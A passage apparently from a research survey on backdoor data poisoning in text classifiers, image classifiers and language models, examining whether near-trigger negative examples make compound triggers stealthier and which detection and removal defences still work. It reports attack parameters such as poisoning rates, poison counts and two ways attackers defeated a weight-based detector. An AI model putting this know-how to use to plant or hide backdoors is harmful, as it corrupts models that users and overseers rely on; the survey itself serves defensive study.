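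The gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that make the model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. A simpler method worked better. The researchers tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) on about 150 prompts each, then ranked each candidate by how often it produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

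Including the real trigger among the candidates gave the defender considerable help. This may be acceptable for a single-token trigger, because a defender could test the whole vocabulary, but nobody could test every phrase of several words. A first-place rank is also not always strong evidence, since in one model 97% of the random candidates produced the unwanted label too. In another model, the trigger ranked only 345th.

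Hughes and colleagues could separate most triggers from jailbreaks with a second measure. It is based on how a candidate trigger changes the link between the input and the model's parameters. The measure needs a list of candidates, so it still requires searching through phrases.

One dataset, whose trigger phrase mentions a particular year, included near-trigger negative examples. According to its description, the clean prompts contained an almost identical phrase with a different year. In the other datasets, the correctly labelled counterparts simply lacked the trigger. The paper does not compare detection with and without the near-identical phrase, so its results don't settle whether negative examples hinder the search.

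Without negative examples, the researchers trained a model to react to various names for one American politician, and it also reacted to the names of two others up to 97% of the time. A defender could have found this backdoor by trying any of the three politicians' names. Correctly labelled prompts about the other two might have prevented their names from revealing the backdoor, but the benchmark does not test this.

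### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the model's weights instead of searching through inputs. The defender needs the fine-tuned model, the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that original. The idea is that training a model to respond to a certain token must change the weights that process that token.

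For each token k, the method calculates:

s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

z(k) = ( s(k) − mean of s(k) in clean models ) / standard deviation of s(k) in clean models

Here ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to one of the model's weight matrices, and x(k) is the typical vector that reaches that matrix when the original model reads the token. The first score measures how strongly the change acts on the token, but it is a poor guide by itself because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The second score corrects for this by comparing each token's first score with the same token's scores in clean models. The method calculates the second score at several places in the network and reports the token with the highest one.

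The method avoids the combinatorial problem by scoring the roughly 50,000 tokens individually instead of testing phrases. It found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, 8 based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models covered six trigger phrases, some used in several separately trained models. A third, slightly larger model gave similar results, but Khilar reports it separately because it had learned the underlying task poorly.

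The training data for all of these models included near-trigger negative examples. Khilar paired each trigger phrase with five decoy phrases that had honest answers, and four of the five shared a word with the trigger. The method had to return a word from the trigger, and a word found only in a decoy counted as a miss. Decoys could mislead the method, which returned decoy words for two of six triggers in an earlier development test with an alternative reference model.

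This is good evidence that a defender can find a trigger despite negative examples, at least in small models. It doesn't show whether negative examples make the trigger harder to find, because Khilar trained no matching models without them. They could conceivably make the trigger easier to find, since a model that must tell similar phrases apart may have to change its weights more for the words that distinguish them.

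The tests used a single artificial task about capital cities, models with at most half a billion parameters, and a trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts. Two attackers who knew about the method defeated it. One left the early layers untrained and then filled them with misleading changes, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models. The other trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, which reduced recovery to zero without making the attack less successful. Both needed control over training, so an attacker who could only supply data could not do either.

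## Do negative examples work the same way in large language models?

In large language models, as in BERT, negative examples can stop fragments of a trigger from activating the backdoor. It is less clear whether negative examples also hide the poisoned data. These models usually answer in free text, so a defender can't count labels in the same way. The most detailed experiment with negative examples in large language models assumed the attacker controlled training and did not test any filter on the training data.

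### What "correctly labelled" means for free text

In review classification, each review has one right label from a short list, whereas a request to a language model for tips on sleeping better has countless acceptable answers. A negative example for a language model keeps the answer it had before the attacker inserted part of the trigger. For instance, a poisoned example might contain the request with the whole trigger, answered by tips that end with a link to a malicious website, while the negative example would contain the request with part of the trigger, answered by the tips alone.

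In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write an ordinary example as a pair (p, s), where p is the prompt and s is the answer. A poisoned example is (p₊, s₊), with both parts changed, and a negative example is (p₋, s), with only the prompt changed. The answer in a negative example is "correct" only in the sense that it is unaltered. One of their datasets, Alpaca, consists of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and some of the answers are presumably wrong. Someone who checks answers for accuracy will therefore find the negative examples no worse than the rest of the data.

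### Counting a feature of the answer

The z-score works only with labels that many examples share, but almost every free-text answer is unique. The defender can instead label each answer by a yes-or-no feature, such as whether it contains a link, refuses the request or switches to another language. The formula stays the same, with p̂ as the share of the word's examples whose answers have the feature and p0 as the share in the whole dataset.

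A well-chosen feature can make the poison much easier to find. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and only their answers contain links. Then p0 is 1%, and a word that appears only in the poisoned examples has a z-score of 99.5, compared with 10 when half the dataset has the target label. To dilute the score to 3, the attacker would have to add the word to about 7,300 of the other examples, or 73 for every poisoned one. With two balanced labels, about ten for every poisoned one would be enough.

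A defender has to guess which feature of the answers to count. Counting links would miss a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code or praise a company, and each extra feature requires more counts and produces more chance findings. The z-score is also unreliable when both the feature and the word are rare. In the same dataset, a word that occurs only once, in an example whose answer has a link, scores about 10. A defender would need to calculate exact probabilities for such words.

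Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, avoided the problem by treating the language model as a classifier. Their defence looks for words that are much more common with one answer than with the others, so it needs a known set of answers such as "positive" and "negative". They left tasks with free-text answers, such as summarising and translating, to future work.

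### The same model with and without negative examples

Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker is a company that trains a language model and offers it to others. Each prompt has two parts, an instruction and an input text, and the compound trigger consists of one common word in each part. Training minimises the sum of three averages:

average loss on ordinary examples + average loss on poisoned examples + average loss on negative examples

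An attacker who controls only the data can't set the weights of these terms directly, but can change how many examples of each kind the data contain. The attack might therefore also work for such an attacker, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

Their best-known result is for LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of 16,000 short messages labelled with six emotions. When the number of poisoned examples was 3% of the dataset's size, the full trigger produced the target label every time. The false triggered rate was at most 2.06% for each of seven kinds of near miss. An unpoisoned model gave the target label to 2.2% to 3.0% of the same inputs, so the backdoor may not have caused the remaining errors.

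They also trained the model without negative examples, and with only two of the five kinds they normally used. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that received the target label when the poisoning rate was 10%.

| Trigger words in the test prompt | Unpoisoned model | No negative examples | Two kinds of negative example | Five kinds of negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words, each in its proper part (full trigger) | 16.50 | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.93 |
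| Instruction word alone, in the instruction | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Input word alone, in the input | 2.41 | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 |
| Input word alone, in the instruction | 2.33 | 93.83 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
| Instruction word alone, in the input | 2.17 | 2.06 | 2.33 | 1.15 |
| Both words in the instruction | 2.97 | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 |
| Both words in the input | 2.81 | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 |
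| Both words, swapped | 2.49 | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 |

The unpoisoned model's 16.50% in the first row may include messages that actually belong to the target class, because the definition of attack success used there does not exclude them, unlike in the other rows.

Without negative examples, the input word triggered the backdoor almost anywhere it appeared, with or without the instruction word. The attacker had meant to plant a compound trigger, but the result was a single-word trigger that a defender could find by trying one word at a time.

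Two kinds of negative example, each with one trigger word in its proper part of the prompt, largely solved this problem for the attacker. But the backdoor still often activated when both words were in the same part, an arrangement that appeared in no training example. The model had learned which words mattered but not exactly where they had to be. The other three kinds of negative example have both words in the wrong places, and adding them brought every rate down to the level of the unpoisoned model.

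Negative examples also seem to increase the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. With 160 poisoned examples, or 1% of the dataset, attack success was 99.87% without negative examples, 39.60% with two kinds and 28.10% with all five. With 480 poisoned examples, it was at or near 100% in all three cases. These results come from one model and one dataset, and attack success did not always rise with the poisoning rate. On another model, BLOOM-7B, it fell from 94.47% to 76.70% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%. The gap at 1% is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment needs repeating.

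The technique was less reliable in models that also take images. The trigger in these models combined a word in the question with a red patch in the image. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone activated it more than 60% of the time despite the negative examples. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the word alone and the patch alone each activated it less than 10% of the time.

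### What someone inspecting the data would see

Huang and colleagues tested seven kinds of near miss but trained on only five, because the other two rarely activated the backdoor anyway. By default, each of the five sets is as large as the set of poisoned examples. At the 3% rate, the attacker adds 480 poisoned and 2,400 negative examples to the 16,000 originals, which together make up 15% of the resulting data. At 10%, the additions make up 37.5%. Using fewer negative examples can undo their effect. When they halved the size of each set in a test on another model, GPT-J-6B, the instruction word alone activated the backdoor 35.11% of the time.

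A data-only attacker would have to get all of these examples past the defender, which would be very difficult with the emotion dataset. Every ordinary example in it has the same one-sentence instruction, and every poisoned example has an extra word in that sentence, so a list of the distinct instructions would expose all of the poison. This check wouldn't work in Alpaca, where the instructions vary. But the attacker samples the doctored examples from the original data and leaves the originals in place, so a search for near-duplicates might find pairs that differ by only a word or two.

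The negative examples make the poison harder to detect from word counts than it was in the 2021 attack by Yang and colleagues. In that attack, the full set of trigger words always appeared with the target label. Here, three of the five negative sets contain both trigger words in the wrong places, so the pair no longer reveals the poison unless the defender also records where each word appears.

The next table shows this for the earlier case of 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, where only poisoned answers contain links. It assumes five negative sets of 100 examples each and trigger words that occur nowhere else. The figures are calculated from the ratios, not measured.

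| What the defender counts | Examples containing it | Share with a link in the answer | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word, anywhere | 500 | 20% | 43 |
| Both trigger words, anywhere | 400 | 25% | 48 |
| One trigger word, in its proper part | 300 | 33% | 56 |
| Both trigger words, each in its proper part | 100 | 100% | 99.5 |

All four scores are very high because links are rare. If the defender has chosen the right feature, this many negative examples would not hide even a single trigger word.

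### Stealth in prompts and stealth in training data

Huang and colleagues describe their attack as stealthier than earlier ones, but their measure of stealth is how much the trigger disturbs the wording of a prompt. On a dataset of tweets, adding one word to the instruction raised its perplexity by 374, and adding two raised it by 783. Splitting the trigger between the instruction and the input therefore makes each part look less odd. The split gave no advantage for the prompt as a whole, where perplexity rose by 27 with the split trigger and by 24 to 25 with both words in the same part. These results would be the same if the attacker had used no negative examples.

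The defences they tested also check prompts while the model is in use. ONION, the perplexity test described earlier, removed none of the instruction words and 12.1% of the input words. A method that removes words with unusually high attention scores left attack success above 95%. For triggers that included an image patch, a test that overlays other pictures on the image caught fewer than 30% of triggered inputs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. They didn't test filters for training data because they assumed the attacker controlled training, so their results can't show whether negative examples help poisoned data get through a filter.

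### Do larger models learn exact triggers by themselves?

If large models learned to react only to the exact trigger, attackers would not need negative examples to prevent accidental activation. One result from Raghuram and colleagues suggests that they may learn this. Without using negative examples, they added a three-word phrase to the end of 181 favourable film reviews and left the labels unchanged. The model then classified 99.23% of unfavourable test reviews containing the whole phrase as positive, but only 20.94% of those containing just one of its words. When they put the phrase in other positions, the rate for the single word was between 16% and 24%.

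The model tested, FLAN-T5-small, has only 80 million parameters. The usual version of BERT, which reacted readily to fragments in the 2021 experiments, has about 110 million, so size can't explain why FLAN-T5-small reacted less. The attacks also differed. Yang and colleagues tested a whole-sentence trigger in reviews whose labels the attacker had changed. Raghuram and colleagues report similar general trends for a model with 780 million parameters, but they give no results for how it responds to partial triggers.

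Longer fragments often did activate the backdoor. In another experiment, the researchers used a four-word trigger and fine-tuned the model on IMDB and Yelp reviews. The table shows the percentage of unfavourable reviews that the model classified as positive. The last column gives the rate for an unpoisoned model on reviews containing the full trigger.

| Test reviews | Full trigger | First three words | Last two words | All but the third word | Unpoisoned model, full trigger |
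|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 64.5 | 16.5 |
| IMDB | 100.0 | 46.5 | 33.0 | 24.2 | 7.0 |
| Yelp | 100.0 | 50.5 | 38.2 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Amazon | 100.0 | 56.4 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 6.3 |

The third word clearly mattered most, and the trigger worked without the whole phrase. It also worked on at least 95.6% of the SST-2 reviews when the researchers replaced the third word with any of three synonyms. The low rate for a single word in the earlier test is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned an exact trigger. Fragments worked best on SST-2, perhaps because its texts are short and an added phrase makes up more of each one.

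These results mean that a defender who builds up a trigger one word at a time may fail to find it, even if the attacker used no negative examples, as Raghuram and colleagues point out. But a defender who tries short phrases has a good chance of finding one that activates the backdoor, even if it leaves out a word of the trigger or uses a synonym.

Some evidence comes from larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a three-word trigger followed them. The data also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was to refuse, but no near-trigger examples. The model still behaved normally in most tests with a similar-looking trigger. In one of their experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia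 model, a few batches of entirely poisoned data caused some false activation, which further training on clean data soon reduced.

Other models of similar size were much less exact. Without negative examples, LLaMA-7B reacted to one word of a two-word trigger up to 99.96% of the time, and some models in the ToxScreen benchmark reacted to the wrong politicians' names. The kind of near miss probably matters more than the size of the model. Souly and colleagues used an unusual phrase as the trigger and tested a different phrase that resembled it, while Huang and colleagues used two common words and tested each by itself. A model can tell two distinctive phrases apart and still react to a fragment of either. None of these studies tested fragments on models of different sizes trained without negative examples, so they can't show whether larger models need fewer negative examples to learn an exact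 trigger.

### How many poisoned examples does a large model need?

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, attack success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

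Huang and colleagues concluded that larger models need more poisoned data. In their tests, LLaMA-7B reached 100% attack success at a poisoning rate of 3%, while LLaMA-13B needed at least 5% and LLaMA-30B at least 10% to perform similarly. But the results were erratic. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the smallest model had the lowest success rate, and success on the largest fell from 96.5% to 50.3% when the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 5%. This is weak evidence against the much larger study, although compound triggers with negative examples may behave differently from the simpler triggers in that study.

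The 250-document figure comes from data without negative examples. Adding five negative documents for each poisoned one would add 1,250 more, still a tiny part of such a dataset. But Huang and colleagues' results at 1% suggest that the negative documents could also raise the number of poisoned ones needed. Nobody appears to have measured this in a model trained from scratch.

Negative examples may also matter less for hiding a trigger word when the amount of poison is small and stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the defender counts a feature that is common among the answers, the trigger's z-score stays the same as the dataset grows, while the scores of ordinary words with a slight imbalance keep rising. The trigger could then be hard to pick out among them, even with no negative examples to dilute its score. If only the poisoned answers have the feature, the trigger's score also grows,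 roughly with the square root of the dataset's size, and the trigger should remain visible.

### Recent work on screening instruction data

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, still describe defences for instruction-tuned models as underexplored. Their method changes the training instead of screening the data. It adds the defender's triggers, merges them with the attacker's into a single backdoor and then removes that backdoor with further training.

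Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do screen the data, and their method works with free-text answers. For each example, it calculates the gradient for the model's output layer, which describes how training on that example would change the layer. It then measures whether this change is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many:

p_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_k)

H = −( Σ p_j log p_j ) / log k

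The σ values are the strengths of the change along its k = 16 strongest directions. H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that H is higher for poisoned examples because, they say, these examples must teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and response.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, including the two-part trigger of Huang and colleagues. The method found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations. On one dataset, almost half of the examples it flagged for the two-part trigger were clean. Two older filters that group similar examples either missed some poisoned examples or discarded far more clean data in several tests.

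The description of the two-part attack mentions only the inserted trigger words, not negative examples, so this probably wasn't a test of the full 2023 attack. Negative examples would probably make little difference to GradSentry because it scores each example separately. Other examples can't change a poisoned example's score, although they might shift the automatic threshold. Filters that compare examples with one another lack this protection. The choice of backdoor is a bigger uncertainty. Every poisoned answer in these tests ended with the same suspicious link, and GradSentry might do worse when the altered answers look ordinary.

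Simpler filters can fail because they flag the wrong kind of anomaly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that two filters, one for inputs with high perplexity and one for answers with high loss, caught few poisoned examples at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. The loss filter's AUC on the three tasks was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. An AUC of zero means that every poisoned example had lower loss than every clean one, so a filter for unusually low loss would have separated the two groups perfectly. The comparison did not include negative examples, which might make the poisoned answers harder to learn and so raise their loss. That would make the reversed filter less effective, but this remains to be tested.

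## Which defences still work when the training data contain negative examples?

Several defences still work on image classifiers whose training data contained negative examples. The most successful ones change how the model learns instead of relying on the trigger to stand out. There is much less evidence for text. One study tested defences against the 2021 attack by Yang and colleagues, but those defences edited the trained model's inputs and did not examine its training data.

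### Breaking the trigger in incoming text

A compound trigger works only if all its words are present, so a defender can disable it by changing any one of them. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022), in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, planted the 2021 backdoor in a BERT classifier for toxic comments and then tried this defence. They altered 30% of the words in each incoming comment, skipping very common words such as "the". One method replaced words with synonyms, another deleted a character from each chosen word, and a third hid words and let BERT fill the gaps. They also tried translating whole comments into German and back. None of these methods requires the defender to know the trigger.

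The table shows the results for 5,000 comments, with ONION, the perplexity defence described earlier, for comparison.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.18 | 82.44 | – |
| ONION | 67.76 | 68.91 | 32.0 |
| Synonyms | 26.95 | 80.23 | 0.3 |
| Synonyms with the same part of speech | 22.68 | 81.54 | 25.4 |
| Hidden words refilled by BERT | 34.76 | 81.19 | 37.5 |
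| One character deleted per word | 34.05 | 80.35 | 0.1 |
| Translation into German and back | 43.43 | 79.88 | 141.9 |

ONION did worst on both measures, probably because the trigger words are not rare. Deleting characters took seconds and lowered accuracy by about two points.

The chance of changing a trigger word explains much of the improvement. If the trigger had three words, as in the main 2021 attack, and each had a 30% chance of changing, all three would stay intact 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time. That is close to the results for deleted characters and refilled words, though the match may be partly coincidence, since the classifier's ordinary mistakes should add a few points.

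Negative examples probably helped the defender here by making the backdoor depend on every word of the trigger. In the older fixed-sentence attack on the same dataset, fragments of the trigger sentence nearly always activated the backdoor, so changing a few words might have done little to stop it. Sagar and colleagues did not test this explanation by trying their edits on a model trained without negative examples.

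The edits make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all. With character deletion, an attacker who could submit the same text five times would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, if the defence made new random edits each time. Altering more words cut attack success to about 10% with little loss of clean accuracy. But the edits can mangle a sentence. In one example, synonym replacement turned "want" into "neediness". A toxicity classifier may cope with that, but it could be a bigger problem for a model that has to respond to the text.

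### Looking for a word or patch that dominates the decision

Yang and colleagues suggested flagging inputs where a single word receives nearly all the attention, but they did not test this defence. In the cases they illustrated, the signal remained when the training data contained negative examples.

A defender might also apply this check to training data by training a model on it and looking for a word that repeatedly dominates the attention in examples with the same label. The poisoned examples should show this pattern because they contain the whole trigger. But the 2021 attacker altered the model's word vectors directly, and a backdoor learned from data alone might produce different attention patterns. In the closest result for large language models, the compound trigger of Huang and colleagues still worked against a defence that removes high-attention words.

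Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea on images in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Four of the six researchers had also designed the blended and patch attacks described earlier. SentiNet, one of the defences they tested, looks for a small region of an image that dominates the model's decision. STRIP mixes each image with others and flags it if the prediction hardly changes. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes models learn poisoned examples unusually fast, so it isolates the examples the model learns first and trains the model to forget them.

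The table gives results on CIFAR-10. SentiNet wrongly flagged 5% of clean images and STRIP about 10%.

| Attack | Poison found by SentiNet (%) | Poison found by STRIP (%) | Attack success after ABL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.7 |
| Patch with negative examples | 94.4 | 0.5 | 99.9 |
| Source-specific, with negative examples | 100.0 | 50.7 | 99.0 |
| Ordinary blended picture | 2.2 | 14.0 | 6.9 |
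| Blended picture with negative examples | 1.4 | 0.9 | 95.1 |

STRIP and ABL did much worse against the patch attack with negative examples than against the ordinary one. This makes sense if the prediction also depends on the rest of the image. Mixing in other images, as STRIP does, would then change the prediction, and the poisoned examples would take longer to learn, which would make them harder for ABL to isolate. However, the two attacks also use different triggers, so negative examples may not explain the whole difference. ABL also failed against two attacks without negative examples.

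SentiNet's results are inflated because the researchers gave it the locations of the patches. Even with this help, it found only 22.1% of the source-specific poison among traffic signs. It couldn't find the blended trigger with or without negative examples, because that trigger covers the whole image. A dominant word or patch may therefore remain a useful signal, but a defender can't rely on it.

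### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should not train a model in the usual way and then hope that the poison stands out. A defender who controls training can instead make ordinary examples hard to learn. Their method, confusion training, uses a small set of trusted clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which change at random at every step. The model trains on these and on the suspect data at the same time, minimising:

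[ loss on suspect data + (λ − 1) × loss on mislabelled clean images ] / λ

With λ = 20, the mislabelled images have 95% of the weight. They prevent the model from learning the normal link between an image's content and its label. But they contain no trigger, so the model can still learn to link the trigger to the target label. The defender then flags examples whose labels the model still predicts. The full method repeats this six times, each time keeping a smaller set of the most suspicious examples for further training.

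The next table shows results for four attacks with negative examples. The warped-image attack is WaNet. The clean images discarded include any negative examples that the method removed.

| Attack | Negative examples per poisoned one | CIFAR-10: poison removed (%) | CIFAR-10: clean images discarded (%) | CIFAR-10: attack success before and after (%) | Traffic signs: poison removed (%) | Traffic signs: clean images discarded (%) |
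|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-specific | 1 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 99.6 → 1.2 | 98.5 | 2.4 |
| Patch | 1 | 96.0 | 2.8 | 100.0 → 1.4 | 94.2 | 2.6 |
| Blended picture | 2 | 96.2 | 3.5 | 84.8 → 2.2 | 98.3 | 1.6 |
| Warped image | 2 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 93.9 → 1.0 | 99.6 | 0.6 |

No other defence in the study's main comparison worked against all of these attacks on both datasets, but some of the poison was easier to detect than in the earlier tests. On CIFAR-10, the cluster detector SPECTRE removed 77.8% of the patch poison and 90.2% of the blended poison, perhaps because the researchers used a much larger network. It removed none of either type from the traffic-sign dataset.

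The method's success makes sense because negative examples hide the trigger only if the model can use image content to tell them from poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker adds 150 poisoned images and 150 negative ones spread evenly over ten classes. About 55% of the images with the trigger then have the target label, and about 5% have each of the other labels. A model that can't use image content does best by predicting the target label whenever it sees the trigger. Even with twice as many negative examples as poisoned ones, 40% of the images with the trigger have the target label, and about 7% have each of the others.

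Negative examples can also help the defender once most of the poison is gone. In the patch attack on CIFAR-10, removing 96% of the poison leaves about six poisoned images. If most of the 150 negative examples remain, the retrained model learns from many more correctly labelled images with the trigger than mislabelled ones. Partial word triggers wouldn't help this way, because they don't contradict the poisoned examples.

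Confusion training has several costs:

- It took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor, compared with 77 for Spectral Signatures.
- The main tests used 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, the method discarded 17.2% of clean images in the patch attack and 21.4% in the blended attack. Attack success still fell to 0.6% and 2.1%, and clean accuracy stayed just under 92%.
- It often failed with two of the four network designs that the researchers tried. They recommend networks that are easy to train, and point out that the defender can clean the data with one network and train another on the result.

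The method was somewhat less effective at finding the patch and blended poison when it made up only 0.1% of the data. The researchers also tested malware data, but not text. In the 2021 text attack, examples containing all the trigger words always have the target label, so a model should in principle still be able to learn the link during confusion training. It is unclear whether this would work with a pretrained language model, which already represents much of the text's content.

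### ASSET

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, also train a model to separate poison from clean data, but they pull it in two directions. The defender needs about 1,000 trusted images without labels. Training alternates between two steps, which together aim to minimise:

average of V over trusted images − average of L over suspect images

V is the variance of the model's scores across classes, so reducing it on trusted images makes those scores more equal. L is the model's prediction error, or loss, and the minus sign means that training increases it on the suspect data. Clean images appear in both sets, so the steps largely cancel out for them, but poisoned images appear only in the suspect data and end up with unusually high loss.

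When few images are poisoned, the second step would mostly affect clean images. ASSET therefore uses a small extra network to pick the most suspicious images in each batch and applies the step only to those. To choose a cut-off, it ignores the half of the data with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the rest and flags images that are extremely unlikely under that curve. This assumes that less than half of the data is poisoned.

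Of the seven attacks in the main comparison on CIFAR-10, only WaNet is designed to include negative examples. ASSET found 90.7% of the WaNet poison and discarded 8.1% of the clean images. Attack success fell from 99.4% to 1.9%. Confusion training did slightly better, finding 95.8% of the poison and discarding 2.6% of the clean images.

Against the other six attacks, ASSET discarded at most 0.75% of clean images. It discarded a larger share against WaNet, and many of those images may be negative examples, since the trusted images contain no warps to cancel out the second step. Pan and colleagues don't report which images caused the false alarms. A defender would probably be happy to lose the negative examples, but discarding them is scored as an error.

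ASSET was more reliable than confusion training in other conditions. In one clean-label attack, ASSET detected 92% of the poison and confusion training detected none. When images poisoned with a blended trigger made up a fifth of CIFAR-10, confusion training missed 3,659 of the 10,000 poisoned images and ASSET missed 13. Pan and colleagues also tested the defences on data used to fine-tune pretrained image models, a setting closer to how people usually build text classifiers. Across the four attacks they tried, ASSET detected at least 95.2% of the poison, while confusion training detected between 0% and 94.6%. None of those four attacks is designed to use negative examples, and the main comparison did not include the source-specific, patch and blended attacks from the previous table.

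The paper also gives a theoretical argument that a good detector should exist. If D is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned data, the smallest possible average error of a detector is:

½ × (1 − D)

D is 1 when the two kinds of data never overlap, so a perfect detector exists in that case, but the formula doesn't provide a way to find it. The assumption of no overlap is also less safe for triggers made of ordinary words, because an honest review could contain all of them.

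### Training that ignores suspicious labels

Some defences try to prevent the backdoor without finding all the poison. Decoupling-Based Backdoor Defense (DBD), one of the most successful in Qi and colleagues' tests, first trains the network on images without their labels, so mislabelled images can't link the trigger to the target class at this stage. It then uses the labels, treating the less credible ones with caution. On CIFAR-10, DBD reduced attack success to 2.0–2.6% for all four attacks with negative examples. Clean accuracy was 90.9–92.7%, about one or two points lower than without a defence.

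DBD needs much more training, with 1,000 passes through the data before the labels are restored and 200 afterwards. Two attacks that don't use negative examples still succeeded nearly 90% of the time against it, so it is not a general solution. Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue found in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* that DBD can fail when the poisoned images already form a cluster after the first stage.

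### Voting with a guaranteed bound

A defender can also limit the influence of added examples whatever they contain. Suppose the defender splits the training data into separate parts using a fixed rule that looks at each example individually. The defender then trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has A votes and the runner-up has B, then r added examples can't have changed the result if:

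A − B > 2r

The factor of 2 is needed because a model that switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. For example, if 101 models split 90 to 11, the lead is 79 votes and the result is safe against 39 added examples.

Negative examples can't weaken this guarantee, because it applies to any added examples, whatever their labels. But they count towards r. A guarantee against the 50 poisoned examples that Wallace and colleagues used would require at least 101 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 670 of the 67,439 passages. If the attacker also added six negative examples per poisoned one, as in 2021, the total would be 350, and the guarantee would require at least 701 models, each trained on about 96 passages.

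Models trained on so little data would probably disagree often, and the guarantee covers only inputs where the winning class leads by enough votes. The vote might resist larger attacks than the formula guarantees, because many models would be trained on little or no poison, but measuring this would take an experiment.

### Planting a backdoor for defence

In Liu and colleagues' defence, the defender adds a second backdoor that cancels out the attacker's. The defender first selects 5% of the training images as suspicious and estimates their true labels. If the estimate differs from the given label, the defender corrects the label and stamps a tiny black square in the corner of the image. The model then learns to give an image with both the attacker's trigger and the stamp its ordinary label. Once the model is in use, the defender stamps every input.

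The stamped images are a kind of negative example for the defender, because they contain the attacker's trigger and, if the estimates are right, have correct labels. The defender doesn't need to find all the poison to use this method. The defender can also classify each input with and without the stamp and reject it if the two predictions differ.

It needs the suspicious images to include enough poison, and negative examples can interfere with selecting them. Liu and colleagues mainly looked for images that the model learned quickly, the same signal that ABL uses. This worked less well against WaNet than against most of the other attacks. Clean accuracy was also lower, because many clean images ended up among the suspects, but it was still higher than with either of the two defences in the main comparison.

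WaNet poison made up 10% of the data in these tests, far more than in the patch and blended attacks by Qi and colleagues. If the defender picked 2,500 suspects from CIFAR-10 and only 150 images were poisoned, at most 6% of the suspects could be poison. Negative examples among the suspects should do little harm, because a good label estimate would match their given labels and the defender would leave them unstamped. The study did not test the defence against the patch or blended attack.

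### Defensive poisoning in language models

The method of Kim and Lee for instruction-tuned models, which merges the attacker's backdoor with the defender's and removes both, uses a similar idea. They add four triggers of their own, each to 1% of the training data, and pair them with answers made of random words. The removal step needs only 128 clean examples and minimises:

ordinary loss − λ · log σ( P(normal answer) / P(random answer) )

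Both probabilities are for instructions that contain one of the defender's triggers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part of the formula preserves the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, and the second rewards it for giving the normal answer the higher probability.

In tests with four kinds of trigger that made models respond abusively, attack success fell from between 84% and 96% to at most 0.9% on Llama2-7B, and from between 49% and 88% to at most 0.5% on Qwen3-8B. The share of good answers to ordinary instructions fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points on Qwen3-8B. On Llama2-7B, it rose for two triggers, fell for one and stayed the same for the other. Each test used 218 instructions, so a success rate of 0.9% means two abusive answers.

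None of these attacks used negative examples. Such examples could matter here, because a model that has learned to react only to the attacker's exact trigger may keep that backdoor separate from the defender's. Removing the defender's triggers might then leave the attacker's intact.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) train the suspect model on unrelated clean data and then make it unlearn that data. They report that this also removes existing backdoors. Ordinary unlearning worked but damaged the model's watermark, a hidden signature that proves ownership, so they developed a gentler version that turns the model's internal vectors for the added data in the opposite direction.

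This version reduced attack success from more than 93% to at most 1% on three models. The models became slightly worse at predicting the text of simple stories, with perplexity rising from 5.5–5.8 to 6.1–7.3. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 billion parameters in the text and 7 or 8 billion in the results table.

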